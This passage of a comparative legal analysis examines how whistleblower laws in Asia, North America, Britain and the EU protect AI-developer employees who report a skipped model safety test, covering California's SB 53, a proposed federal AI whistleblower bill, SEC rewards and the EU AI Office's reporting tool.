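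A small office may also lack a proper reporting channel, because only employers with more than 300 workers must set up a system for internal reports. Smaller employers need only make an effort to do so.

### South Korea's list of laws

South Korea's *Act on the Protection of Public Interest Whistleblowers* (2011, text from UNODC) uses a similar list. A report must concern conduct that harms public health and safety, the environment, consumers or fair competition, and that is either punishable under a listed law or subject to certain administrative sanctions.

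South Korea's list of covered laws grew from 180 in 2011 to 471 by 2023, according to a commentary by its Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission, *「공익신고자 보호법」 조문별 해설서* (2023). In 2021 the Commission discussed extending protection to reports of all illegal acts (Moon, *Public Interest Reports Expanded to 'All Illegal Acts'... Anti-Corruption Commission Seeks Opinions*), but the 2023 commentary still describes a list.

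Once a report qualifies, the protection is strong. Harm that an employer inflicts within two years of the report counts as retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. The Commission cites a Seoul High Court ruling that sets an unusually high standard of proof, requiring the employer to show a clear reason why it would have acted the same way without any of the events surrounding the report. The Commission can also order protective measures and charge an employer that does not comply. Whistleblowers may report anonymously through a lawyer.

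Getting this help can be cumbersome. Someone who reports to the police or a regulator must apply separately to the Commission for protection, as 정 (2026) explains in *복기왕 국회의원, 공익신고 뒤 ‘혼자 버티는 구조’ 바꾼다*. The National Assembly's research service found that very few people do. The article describes a bill introduced in February 2026 that would link the two procedures automatically.

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. The whistleblower statute's 2023 list of laws predates the Act, and it is unclear whether legislators have since added it. If they have not, an employee in Seoul could report a real breach of the Act and still have no protection under the statute, unless the same facts also breached a listed law. Anyone considering such a report should check the current list with the Commission first.

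The AI Basic Act does apply to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. If the Californian developer offers its model in South Korea, a decision in California could breach Korean law. But the act may not have required the missing test. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes one of nine amendment bills introduced between late June and early August 2026, which would let the government designate and manage high-risk models. Its sponsors consider the existing safety rules inadequate. The government also planned to postpone fines under the act by at least a year, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*.

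### India and Singapore

India's parliament passed the Whistle Blowers Protection Act in 2014, but more than a decade later the government had not brought it into force. Even in force, it would not help most AI staff, because it covers complaints about public servants. The Companies Act 2013 requires listed companies, and some others that take public deposits or borrow heavily, to let employees report genuine concerns and to protect them from victimisation. An AI developer's private subsidiary in Bengaluru usually falls outside this rule, so its staff must rely on their contracts, company policy and general labour law.

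Singapore has no general whistleblower statute either. Some statutes protect particular reports, such as complaints about workplace safety. An employee dismissed for another kind of report can claim wrongful dismissal under the Employment Act and ask for compensation or reinstatement. The employee normally has only one month after the job ends to begin the claim.

### Reporting on a Chinese AI developer

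China has frontier AI developers of its own but no general whistleblower statute to protect an employee who learns of a danger at one of them. The Labour Contract Law gives some indirect protection by requiring employers to have a legal ground for dismissal. An employee who is dismissed unlawfully can ask for the job back or receive twice the normal severance pay. But employers may dismiss staff without notice for a serious breach of company rules, and a developer could treat the disclosure of confidential test results as such a breach.

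Chinese policy does encourage some reports to the authorities. In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a whistleblower system that would reward and strictly protect insiders who report serious violations or major hidden risks. The Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report conduct that endangers network security and requires officials to keep the informant's details confidential. These rules give an AI employee a lawful way to report to a regulator, but they lack protections found in the Japanese and Korean statutes, such as a presumption that a later dismissal was retaliation.

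An informal warning can be dangerous even if it stays inside China. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues in a private chat group about the illness later called COVID-19. Police reprimanded him for spreading false information. The authorities withdrew the reprimand in March 2020, after his death. Li had not used an official channel, and an engineer who alerted researchers at other companies would take a similar risk.

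Reporting abroad is far more dangerous. Article 111 of the Criminal Law punishes anyone who unlawfully supplies state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation or person, normally with five to ten years in prison and with up to life in especially serious cases. Article 113 also allows the death penalty if the harm to the country is particularly grave. The revised State Secrets Law, in force since 1 May 2024, allows the authorities to classify scientific and technological information. Secrecy officials, not judges, determine whether disputed material is a state secret. Under a 2001 judicial interpretation, "intelligence" can include unclassified, unpublished information about national security or national interests, so an employee cannot assume that an unmarked document is safe to share.

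Two other Chinese rules can apply even when no state secret is involved. Since March 2021, it has been a separate crime to unlawfully supply a company's trade secrets to a foreign body. The Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval.

China's Criminal Law also applies to offences that its citizens commit abroad. A Chinese engineer in Singapore or California can therefore still face prosecution under Chinese secrecy law, generally without the protection of Chinese labour law.

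American legislators may add to the temptation. Bills introduced in Congress in April and November 2025 would reward people, including those who are not American citizens, for reporting illegal exports of AI chips, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026). The sponsors had exports to China in mind, and an employee of a Chinese developer might be well placed to report them. The bills would also forbid retaliation, but no American law can protect that employee, or relatives who remain in China, from Chinese prosecutors.

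### Seven countries compared

| Country | Private staff covered | Danger without illegality covered | Outside reporting protected | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Only by general dismissal law | Possibly, case by case | Only as a last resort | Up to six months' pay |
| Canada (Quebec) | By a rarely used criminal offence and general dismissal law | Not by the criminal offence | To Canadian law enforcement, about an offence | Reinstatement and lost pay, after two years' service |
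| Japan | Yes | No | Yes, under conditions | Dismissal is void |
| South Korea | Yes | No | Yes, to authorities | Protective order from the Commission |
| India | Mainly in listed companies | Depends on company policy | No general protection | Company procedure |
| Singapore | Only by general dismissal law | No specific rule | Only under particular statutes | Compensation or reinstatement |
| China | Only by general dismissal law | No general protection | Limited at home; reporting abroad may be a crime | Reinstatement or double severance pay |

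## What may be reported, and whose law must be broken

Any of the five employees who know about the missing safety test could report that the developer broke a law, perhaps because a statute required the test. Or they could warn that the untested model might seriously hurt people, whether or not any law forbids its release. Most whistleblower statutes protect the first kind of report, but fewer protect the second.

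A multinational company may also break another country's law. British law protects reports of such a breach. California law apparently does not, and the EU Whistleblower Directive covers only breaches of EU law.

The difference between lawbreaking and danger also affects what evidence an employee can safely hand over. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has protected people from lawsuits and prosecution for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer. But they must do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* by the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. An employee who gives officials confidential test results to warn of a danger that breaks no law does not have this immunity.

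### California's general statute

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code is the main protection for AI staff inside the state, though it failed to help Daramola because he worked in Montreal. It covers employees in every industry, who may report to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that a report can qualify even if the recipient already knew about the violation. This helps an employee who complains to the managers who skipped the test.

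Under section 1102.5, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code*, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of a "state or federal statute" or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. The list does not include foreign law, so the section probably does not protect a San Francisco employee who reports only a breach of the EU AI Act. It probably does not protect an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law either.

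### What SB 53 adds

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, although the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

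These duties are part of state law, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reasonably believes that the developer has broken them, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. For most staff, this probably matters more than SB 53's own whistleblower rules. It also means that protection can depend on where the developer made its promise. Skipping the safety test may break Californian law if the published framework includes it, but may break no law if an executive promised it only in an interview.

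SB 53's own rules go further than section 1102.5 by protecting some warnings about dangers that break no law. However, the employee must meet several conditions:

- They must be a "covered employee", which means someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
- They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety.
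- The danger must come from a catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.
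- The report must go to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

The definition of a covered employee is vague. LawAI thinks it might include anyone who works on information security, since model theft can be a critical safety incident, or it might include only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. An engineer who notices a danger while working on something else may not know whether they qualify until a court decides.

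The danger itself must also meet strict conditions. A risk of 49 deaths is too small, and so is a risk of hundreds of deaths spread across separate incidents. A cyberattack of any size does not seem to qualify if a criminal directs it with the model's help, because a human is in charge. LawAI's earlier article, which discussed a draft of SB 53, gave another example of a risk that is not covered: a model that can guide terrorists in building conventional explosives. The enacted version still covers expert help only with the four listed kinds of weapon.

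An employee who meets all the conditions has fairly good remedies. If they show that the report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove that it would have acted the same way anyway. A court can order the developer to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees. LawAI thinks less highly of the state's fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000 per violation.

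### The late amendments

Legislators narrowed SB 53's whistleblower rules before passing the bill. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version described protection for both employees and contractors. A later analysis for the California Legislature lists amendments that removed contractors and cut the maximum civil penalty under the act from $10 million to $1 million.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised these late changes for restricting who qualifies. The San Francisco Public Press article reports that opponents had objected strongly to the early whistleblower provisions. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said just after it passed that he could not recall the reasons for the late amendments. His office later declined to name the people and organisations involved, so it is unclear who asked for the changes.

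The loss of contractors is serious because, according to LawAI, frontier developers often hire them to evaluate models or deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour. But "illusion" is too strong a word for the final law. The draft LawAI described required a risk to more than 100 people, twice the present threshold. The enacted version also created duties, and every employee can report a breach of them. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, likewise credits the law with protecting internal reports and requiring employers to post employees' rights in the workplace.

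SB 53's whistleblower rules do not mention work outside California, so the state's presumption against extraterritoriality suggests that they do not apply there. LawAI assumes that they cover employees whose contracts are under Californian law. That seems too broad after *Smith v. Coupang*, in which such a contract was not enough for section 1102.5 to cover an employee in Seoul. A London researcher whose job is to assess catastrophic risks could meet the definition of a covered employee and still have no claim under SB 53.

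### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315 respectively. New York's legislators dropped a whistleblower section from an early draft of the RAISE Act, and the final act appears to contain none. Staff in New York instead rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which protects employees, former employees and some contractors who report a violation of federal, state or local law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Section 740 can therefore protect someone who reports a breach of the RAISE Act.

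Illinois staff can use the state's general Whistleblower Act, whether or not SB 315 adds further protections. According to LawAI, the Act protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". It also covers breaches of state and federal law, including SB 315.

An engineer in New York or Chicago is thus protected when warning of a danger that breaks no law, even if the engineer is not a safety specialist and does not predict more than 50 casualties. LawAI notes that New York's protection can cover a warning about significant harm to a single person. California, where most American frontier developers have their headquarters, gives most of their staff less protection for such a warning.

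Neither state's general statute lists foreign law among the laws whose violation an employee may report. Neither statute mentions work in another country, and courts in both states presume that state statutes do not apply to events outside the state.

### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would create the first federal whistleblower protection specifically for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with five colleagues from both parties in May 2025. It would protect reports to federal regulators, law enforcement agencies, members of Congress, and supervisors or colleagues with power to address the problem. Its reach depends on how it defines four terms.

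| Term | Definition | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Covered individual | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Staff of outside organisations that test models |
| Employer | Any person in a business affecting commerce who pays the individual for work | A parent company that pays the individual nothing |
| AI violation | A breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security | Breaches of state or foreign law |
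| AI security vulnerability | A security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology | Flaws that do not expose the technology to such acquisition |

The first gap concerns people who may know a great deal about a model but have no contract with its developer. For example, researchers at an independent organisation may test the model under an unpaid partnership. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want the bill to cover anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

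The second gap is less certain. The bill's definition of an employer refers to "any compensation", so an employee of a subsidiary who receives shares from the parent company could argue that the parent is an employer too. But under the definition, the compensation must be given in exchange for work, and the parent could reply that the employee works only for the subsidiary.

### Two objections to "AI violation"

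Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object that it omits breaches of state law. States have regulated AI faster than Congress, so an employee might report a clear breach of SB 53 to a federal agency and have no protection under the federal act. They propose covering breaches of state AI laws and protecting reports to state regulators. The objection is convincing because the duties a frontier developer is most likely to break may be in state law. A Californian employee could still use section 1102.5, but would lose the bill's more generous remedies.

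Their proposal would not help someone who reports a breach of the EU AI Act, because "federal law" means American federal law. Adding state law would not cover such a breach either. An employee in San Francisco would have to describe the problem as a danger instead.

They also object to the words "failure to appropriately respond". The federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers government employees, protects disclosures of a substantial and specific danger regardless of the response. Under the bill, an AI worker would apparently have to show both a danger and an inadequate response. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so a developer could point to almost any action, even a cosmetic one.

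Gitau and colleagues somewhat exaggerate the burden. The bill also protects an employee who reasonably believes that the conduct is an AI violation, so the employee would not have to prove that the response was actually inadequate. But the wording creates another problem for the first person to notice a danger. When they tell their supervisor, the company has not yet had a chance to respond, so there may be no failure to report. A developer could argue that the bill does not cover this first warning, although companies usually want such internal reports. Removing the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues recommend, would solve both problems.

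Even without the phrase, the danger would have to be "substantial and specific". Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal courts have not required a catastrophe before applying this standard. The courts do consider how likely, how imminent and how serious the harm is. An employee who knows only that nobody ran a test would find these questions hard to answer.

### Remedies and work abroad under the bill

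A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, the worker could sue in a federal court and ask for a jury. A worker who won would get the job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including legal fees. No contract could waive these rights, and an arbitration agreement could not stop the worker from using them.

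Gitau and colleagues praise the bill's long time limits for lawsuits, which start at three years from discovering the relevant facts or six years from the retaliation. But the bill borrows the complaints procedure for aviation workers, which has a 90-day deadline, so someone who missed that deadline might also lose the right to sue.

Double back pay may also be worth less than it sounds, because courts have not settled whether back pay includes shares the employee would have received later. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures in which shares make up 44 to 57% of an engineer's pay at Anthropic, and they want the bill to mention shares explicitly.

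The bill contains no statement about work abroad. Its definition of commerce is broad, but in a 1991 job discrimination case the Supreme Court held that similar language was not enough to apply a law abroad. The bill also forbids retaliation "in the terms and conditions of employment", the phrase the D.C. Circuit relied on in *Garvey*. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, courts would probably reject claims from the London researcher and the Montreal engineer.

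A former San Francisco employee who had moved abroad might have a stronger claim, because the bill also covers retaliation after a job ends and that person's employment would have been in the United States.

### The bill's prospects

The bill went to the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions on the day Grassley introduced it. Later, 22 groups urged the committee's chairman to support it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 1792*, shows no further steps as of June 2026.

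That month Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as essential. They also mention whistleblower provisions in a broader draft, the Great American AI Act.

A compromise between the House and Senate on the defence bill appeared to collapse on 8 December 2026, and the two chambers introduced competing versions, according to Political Wire's *GOP in Disarray as Defense Bill Deal Unravels* (2026). It is unclear whether either version contains the whistleblower amendment. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. If the AI Whistleblower Protection Act lapses, supporters would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when they could correct its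 wording.

### Foreign law in Britain and the European Union

In Britain, section 43B of the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects disclosures about crimes, breaches of legal obligations, dangers to anyone's health or safety, and several other wrongs. Under section 43B(2), it is "immaterial" whether the wrong happened in the United Kingdom or elsewhere, and whether British or foreign law applies to it. A researcher in London can therefore report that managers in San Francisco broke a Californian law, provided the researcher reasonably believes that the information tends to show this and that reporting it is in the public interest.

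Section 43B(2) concerns where the wrongdoing happened and does not extend the act to people who work abroad. *Lawson* and *Ravat* determine which workers the act covers. A banker in Singapore such as Smania gains nothing from section 43B(2) because, under those cases, the act does not cover him.

The British rule on dangers has no minimum number of casualties, but it applies only when someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), a case about a possible future breach of law, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "likely" means at least probable. A researcher who thinks a model has a one in a hundred chance of causing mass deaths might seem to fail this test.

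The researcher has a good argument that people can be in danger even when they will probably escape harm. On that reading, the release need only be likely to expose people to a serious risk. SB 53 avoids the difficulty by requiring only a "foreseeable and material risk", although the potential disaster must be far larger.

The Whistleblower Directive takes a narrower approach to foreign law than British law does. Besides the AI Act and the other fields of EU law already described, it covers breaches that harm the EU's financial interests and breaches of its internal market rules. It does not cover a breach of Californian law unless the same conduct breaches EU law. It also generally does not protect a warning about a danger unconnected with EU rules. Even someone who goes to the press over an imminent danger is protected only if they report a breach within the Directive's scope.

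Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act goes further and covers breaches of foreign law in almost the same words as section 43B(2). Germany's narrower statute would probably not protect an employee in Munich who reports conduct by the developer that breaches only SB 53.

### The missing test in San Francisco, London and Dublin

Suppose the developer sells its new model in Europe. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, including by testing how they respond to deliberate attacks. The missing test was part of this evaluation, so the developer broke EU law by skipping it. The developer broke no US federal law, and it broke no California law because it had promised the test in an interview rather than in its SB 53 framework.

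The San Francisco employee tells a supervisor that the company has breached the EU AI Act. Section 1102.5 does not protect this report, because the act is neither a state nor a federal statute. SB 53 would help only if the employee belonged to the narrow group it covers and had reason to expect a catastrophe. Even if Congress had passed the federal bill, it would help only if the employee could also identify a substantial and specific danger.

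A lawyer might still be able to protect the employee by arguing that the company's failure to keep a public promise about safety was a deceptive business practice, which American federal law forbids. Section 1102.5 requires only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, so the employee could qualify even if a court later found that the promise was not deceptive. The employee would be much safer raising this possibility in the original report than after being fired.

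The London researcher can also qualify by making the same report about the EU AI Act, although Britain has left the EU. The Act is a regulation that applies directly in every member state, so it is part of Irish and French law too. The developer might argue that the EU is not a "country or territory", as section 43B(2) requires, but the researcher could rely on the Act as the law of Ireland or France.

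The Dublin analyst's report also qualifies under both the Directive and Irish law. But Irish law excludes wrongdoing that it is the worker's job to detect or investigate, unless the employer's own conduct is involved. The managers who skipped the test work for the parent company, so the developer could argue that this exception does not apply and that a safety analyst who reports the skipped test is only doing their job.

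This argument should fail for a breach of the EU AI Act, because the Directive contains no such exclusion and Irish judges must follow it as far as the wording of Irish law allows. The argument could be more dangerous if the analyst reported only a breach of Californian law. Section 1102.5 has the opposite rule and protects employees even when reporting is part of their job.

The results change if the missing test breaks a different law.

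| What the missing test involves | San Francisco employee | London researcher | Dublin analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breach of the EU AI Act only | Does not qualify, without reason to suspect an American breach too | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| A breach of SB 53 only | Qualifies under section 1102.5 | Qualifies | Probably qualifies under Irish law, but not under the Directive |
| No breach, but a probable danger to a few people | Does not qualify | Qualifies | Probably qualifies under Irish law, but not under the Directive |

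Californian law does not protect the San Francisco employee in the first row for reporting a breach of EU law, even though that employee may work in the same building as the managers who skipped the test. The London researcher in the second row is reporting a breach of Californian law, and British law protects that report.

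## Reporting to an authority in another country

Employees can often report to a foreign authority when their own country has no suitable one. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accepts tips from people like the Montreal engineer, and the EU's AI Office accepts reports from people like the San Francisco employee. The developer may still be free to dismiss an employee who sends one.

An authority may offer a foreign informant up to four things:

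- a reporting channel, which means that it accepts and reads the report;
- confidentiality, which means that it keeps the informant's name from the employer;
- a reward, usually a share of the penalties it collects;
- protection from retaliation, which means that the informant can get a remedy if the employer punishes them.

An authority can provide the first three largely by itself. Protection from retaliation also requires a law that covers the informant's job and a court or agency with power over the employer.

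### Rewards from the SEC

The SEC pays informants even if American law does not protect them from retaliation. People who report breaches of federal securities law can receive 10 to 30% of the money collected if the case leads to penalties of more than $1 million. They don't have to work for the company, but they must report to the SEC itself, even if they have already told another agency or the press (SEC, *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions*, 2024).

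In September 2014 the SEC awarded between $30 million and $35 million to a whistleblower living abroad. According to the SEC (2014), this was its largest whistleblower award up to then and its fourth to a foreign resident. The head of its whistleblower office invited people "from all over the world" to come forward.

The SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2014) came less than six weeks after the Second Circuit decided in *Liu v. Siemens* that Dodd-Frank did not protect a foreign whistleblower from retaliation abroad. In a footnote, the SEC reasoned that *Liu* did not control whether it could grant an award, because Congress had a different focus when it wrote the rules on retaliation, which protect the employment relationship. According to the SEC, an award has a sufficient connection with the United States whenever the information leads to a successful SEC case there under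 American securities law, regardless of the informant's nationality or home, and even if the fraud happened entirely abroad.

This distinction makes sense, but it weakens the argument, which *Daramola* left open to employees abroad, that the focus of Dodd-Frank's anti-retaliation provision is getting information to the SEC. The footnote does not bind a court, but an employer would certainly quote it against those employees.

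The SEC also reduced the 2014 award because the informant had waited too long to report. The informant had been unsure whether the SEC would act, but the SEC did not accept this as an excuse. Employees abroad have another reason to hesitate, because they may have no remedy if they lose their jobs, but waiting could still reduce any award they receive.

Under the SEC rules, someone can qualify for protection from retaliation without meeting the conditions or following the procedure for an award. But they must have given the SEC their information in writing before the retaliation. The rules also generally deny awards to staff whose main duties are compliance or internal audit, if they learned of the problem through that work. The SEC might treat the Dublin safety analyst as one of them. One exception applies if 120 days have passed since the analyst told a supervisor.

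Informants may stay anonymous, but they need a lawyer to submit the tip if they want a reward. Those who do not want a reward can still ask for the programme's extra confidentiality, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Awards and Protections*. The SEC may still have to reveal a name in court proceedings. It may also pass information to foreign authorities, which the American confidentiality rule does not bind, according to the text of Rule 21F-7 on FindLaw. The SEC decides what assurances to ask of them.

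In the 2025 fiscal year, the SEC received about 27,000 tips, mostly from inside the United States. The largest foreign sources were Canada, the United Kingdom, Italy, Germany and China, in that order, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The report gives no total for tips from abroad. The ranking is also a poor guide to how many people abroad use the programme, because two individuals sent about 12,000 of the year's tips.

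Few informants receive money. The SEC made awards to 48 people that year and refused 275. In the 2026 fiscal year it made 65 awards totaling more than $158 million, up from about $60 million the year before (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*).

Suppose the developer had told investors that it ran the safety test on every model. The Montreal engineer could report that claim to the SEC from home. If the SEC collected a $10 million penalty because of the tip, the engineer could receive between $1 million and $3 million. But if the Canadian subsidiary fired the engineer for reporting, Dodd-Frank very probably would not protect them. Canada's criminal offence of retaliation would not apply either, because the SEC does not enforce Canadian law. The engineer would have to rely on Quebec's general dismissal law.

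### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. In November 2025 it opened an online tool for reporting breaches of the Act. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of other AI systems that the Office supervises. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as examples. Eligibility does not depend on where the person lives, so all five employees who know about the missing test could use it.

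People can report anonymously, in any official EU language, and attach documents. A secure inbox lets the Office ask follow-up questions and the sender answer them without giving a name. This is an advantage over an anonymous letter, because investigators rarely understand a technical problem from one message. The Office also runs a separate complaints tool, but its users must identify themselves, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*.

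According to Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, the whistleblower tool covers suspected breaches by providers of general-purpose models, and by providers or deployers of the AI systems that the Office supervises directly. National authorities supervise most other AI systems. The Commission does not appear to have published how many people have used the tool, so it is hard to know whether insiders trust it.

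The AI Office offers whistleblowers no reward. In Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, Karl Koch, founder of a support organisation for AI whistleblowers, compares the office to American regulators, which accept tips from overseas but have limited power to protect the people who send them.

### When the San Francisco employee writes to Brussels

Suppose again that the developer sells the model in Europe and that the AI Act required the missing test. The San Francisco employee reports the omission to the AI Office, which can act on it. If the developer finds out who reported it and dismisses the employee, several laws might help, but each has a gap.

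Under the Whistleblower Directive, a report to an EU body counts the same as a report to a national authority, so the employee chose an accepted route. But it is doubtful whether the Directive protects anyone who works in California for a Californian company, and no EU court clearly has jurisdiction over the dispute.

**Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code.** The employee would again need reasonable cause to suspect a breach of American law, not only of EU law. The section protects reports to "a government or law enforcement agency" but doesn't state whether a foreign agency counts. The employee could argue that the words don't exclude foreign agencies. The developer could answer that California's legislators wanted to help American authorities enforce American law.

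**SB 53.** The AI Office is not among the outside recipients that its whistleblower rules list.

AIWI, Koch's organisation, advises American insiders that they may qualify for SEC protection and should consult a lawyer before they contact the AI Office. The employee works in California, so Dodd-Frank's territorial limits, which defeated Liu's claim, would not be a problem. But the employee would need to write to the SEC as well as the AI Office, before any retaliation, and reasonably believe that the facts relate to a possible breach of securities law.

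The employee would therefore be safer sending the same facts to the California Attorney General, and to the SEC if the developer may have misled investors. The report to the Attorney General should explain which American law the developer may have broken. These reports would still not make the report to Brussels a protected disclosure. The developer could claim that it dismissed the employee for writing to the AI Office and would have done so regardless of the other reports. Under section 1102.5, it would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard that it could still meet.

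Sending documents carries another risk, because the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not cover disclosures to European officials. An employee who uploads internal test results to the AI Office's tool could face a trade secrets lawsuit, even if the results prove a breach of EU law. It may be wiser to describe the missing test in general terms and tell the Office which records to request, since Article 91 of the AI Act allows the Commission to demand information from the developer. A lawyer should check even that description first.

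Anonymity may be the employee's best practical protection, since a developer cannot easily punish someone it cannot identify. It works less well if only six people knew that nobody had run the test. Anonymity can also make a later lawsuit harder, because an employee who claims retaliation normally has to show that the employer knew or suspected who made the report.

### Britain's prescribed persons

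British law makes it easier to report to some outside bodies than to others. The government keeps a list of "prescribed persons", which are mostly regulators, and assigns each one particular subjects. The list includes the Information Commissioner for data protection, for example, and the Financial Conduct Authority for financial services. Under section 43F of the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker who reports to one of these bodies must reasonably believe that the matter falls within its subjects and that the information is substantially true. The second condition is stricter than the one for a report to the employer.

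The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, does not appear to be on the list. It belongs to a government department and has no power to regulate developers. Britain has no general AI regulator that the government could list instead.

The London researcher might still find a suitable recipient. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces workplace safety law, is on the list for dangers that work poses to the public as well as to workers. Read literally, this could include a dangerous AI model. The Executive might have little idea what to do with the report, but the researcher's protection depends on what they reasonably believe about its remit, not on its expertise. MPs are also prescribed persons for every subject on the list, so the researcher could take the same warning to one of them.

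The AI Office, the SEC and the California Attorney General are not prescribed persons. A London researcher who reports to any of them, or to the AI Security Institute, must normally meet the conditions in section 43G:

1. The researcher reasonably believes that the information is substantially true.
2. They do not make the report for personal gain.
3. They have already told the employer or a prescribed person, or they reasonably expect retaliation for doing so. If there is no suitable prescribed person, a reasonable fear that the employer would hide the evidence is also enough.
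4. The report is reasonable in all the circumstances, including who receives it and how serious the problem is.

The researcher could probably meet these conditions by reporting the missing test internally and then writing to the AI Office if managers did nothing. The Office has power over the problem and keeps reports confidential, so a tribunal should be more willing to approve of a report to the Office than one to a newspaper.

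A report to the SEC is riskier if the researcher wants a reward. Under the Act, tribunals must ignore any reward payable under an "enactment" when they decide whether someone acted for personal gain. That word normally means British legislation, so the developer could argue that an American reward still counts as personal gain. A tribunal might reject the argument, but a researcher who applies for the reward would risk losing their British protection.

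The Dublin analyst has a similar problem with American authorities. The Directive protects reports to EU bodies and to the authorities that member states designate, and neither group includes the SEC or the California Attorney General. The analyst can avoid the problem by reporting to the AI Office, which isn't a foreign authority for someone in Ireland.

### Who receives reports in California

The Attorney General is the main state authority that receives reports from AI staff in California. The office enforces SB 53 and, from 2027, must publish anonymised information each year about reports from covered employees. It also runs a general hotline for reporting possible breaches of state or federal law. The London researcher could call it, but would need to meet the conditions in section 43G to keep their British protection.

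Under SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services also receives reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. The law's whistleblower rules do not name that office, which could mislead an employee who reports there. A safety researcher in San Francisco who warns the office of a catastrophic danger may have no protection unless the facts also suggest a breach of state or federal law, though the same warning to the Attorney General could be protected.

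Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the employee each month on what they are doing about the report. SB 53 does not require an employee to use this channel before going to the Attorney General.

### The press and foreign parliaments

American law gives the least protection to employees who go to the press. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not protect two auditors who had given information to a newspaper, because the media are not among the permitted recipients the section lists. British and EU laws protect some disclosures to the press.

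| Law | Going to the press | Going to a foreign parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 806 | Not protected | Not protected, though reports to Congress are |
| California, section 1102.5 | Not a listed recipient | Unclear for evidence to a formal inquiry, otherwise probably not protected |
| Britain, sections 43G and 43H | Protected if reasonable and not for personal gain, usually after an earlier report | The same conditions |
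| EU Whistleblower Directive | Protected if an authority failed to act, or in cases such as imminent danger | Probably the same conditions |

The entry for California is unclear because section 1102.5 also protects people who give evidence to "any public body" holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry, and does not specify that the body must be American. The Directive's recitals mention elected officials alongside the media as possible recipients of a public disclosure.

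Suppose the London researcher and the Dublin analyst both tell their managers about the missing test, and the managers ignore them. Under British rules, the researcher can then go to a journalist if a tribunal would find that reasonable, but under EU rules the analyst normally has to report to an authority first.

Section 43H of the British Act removes the need for an earlier report if the wrongdoing is "exceptionally serious". A researcher with good evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon might qualify, but one who knew only that nobody had run a test would have a much weaker case.

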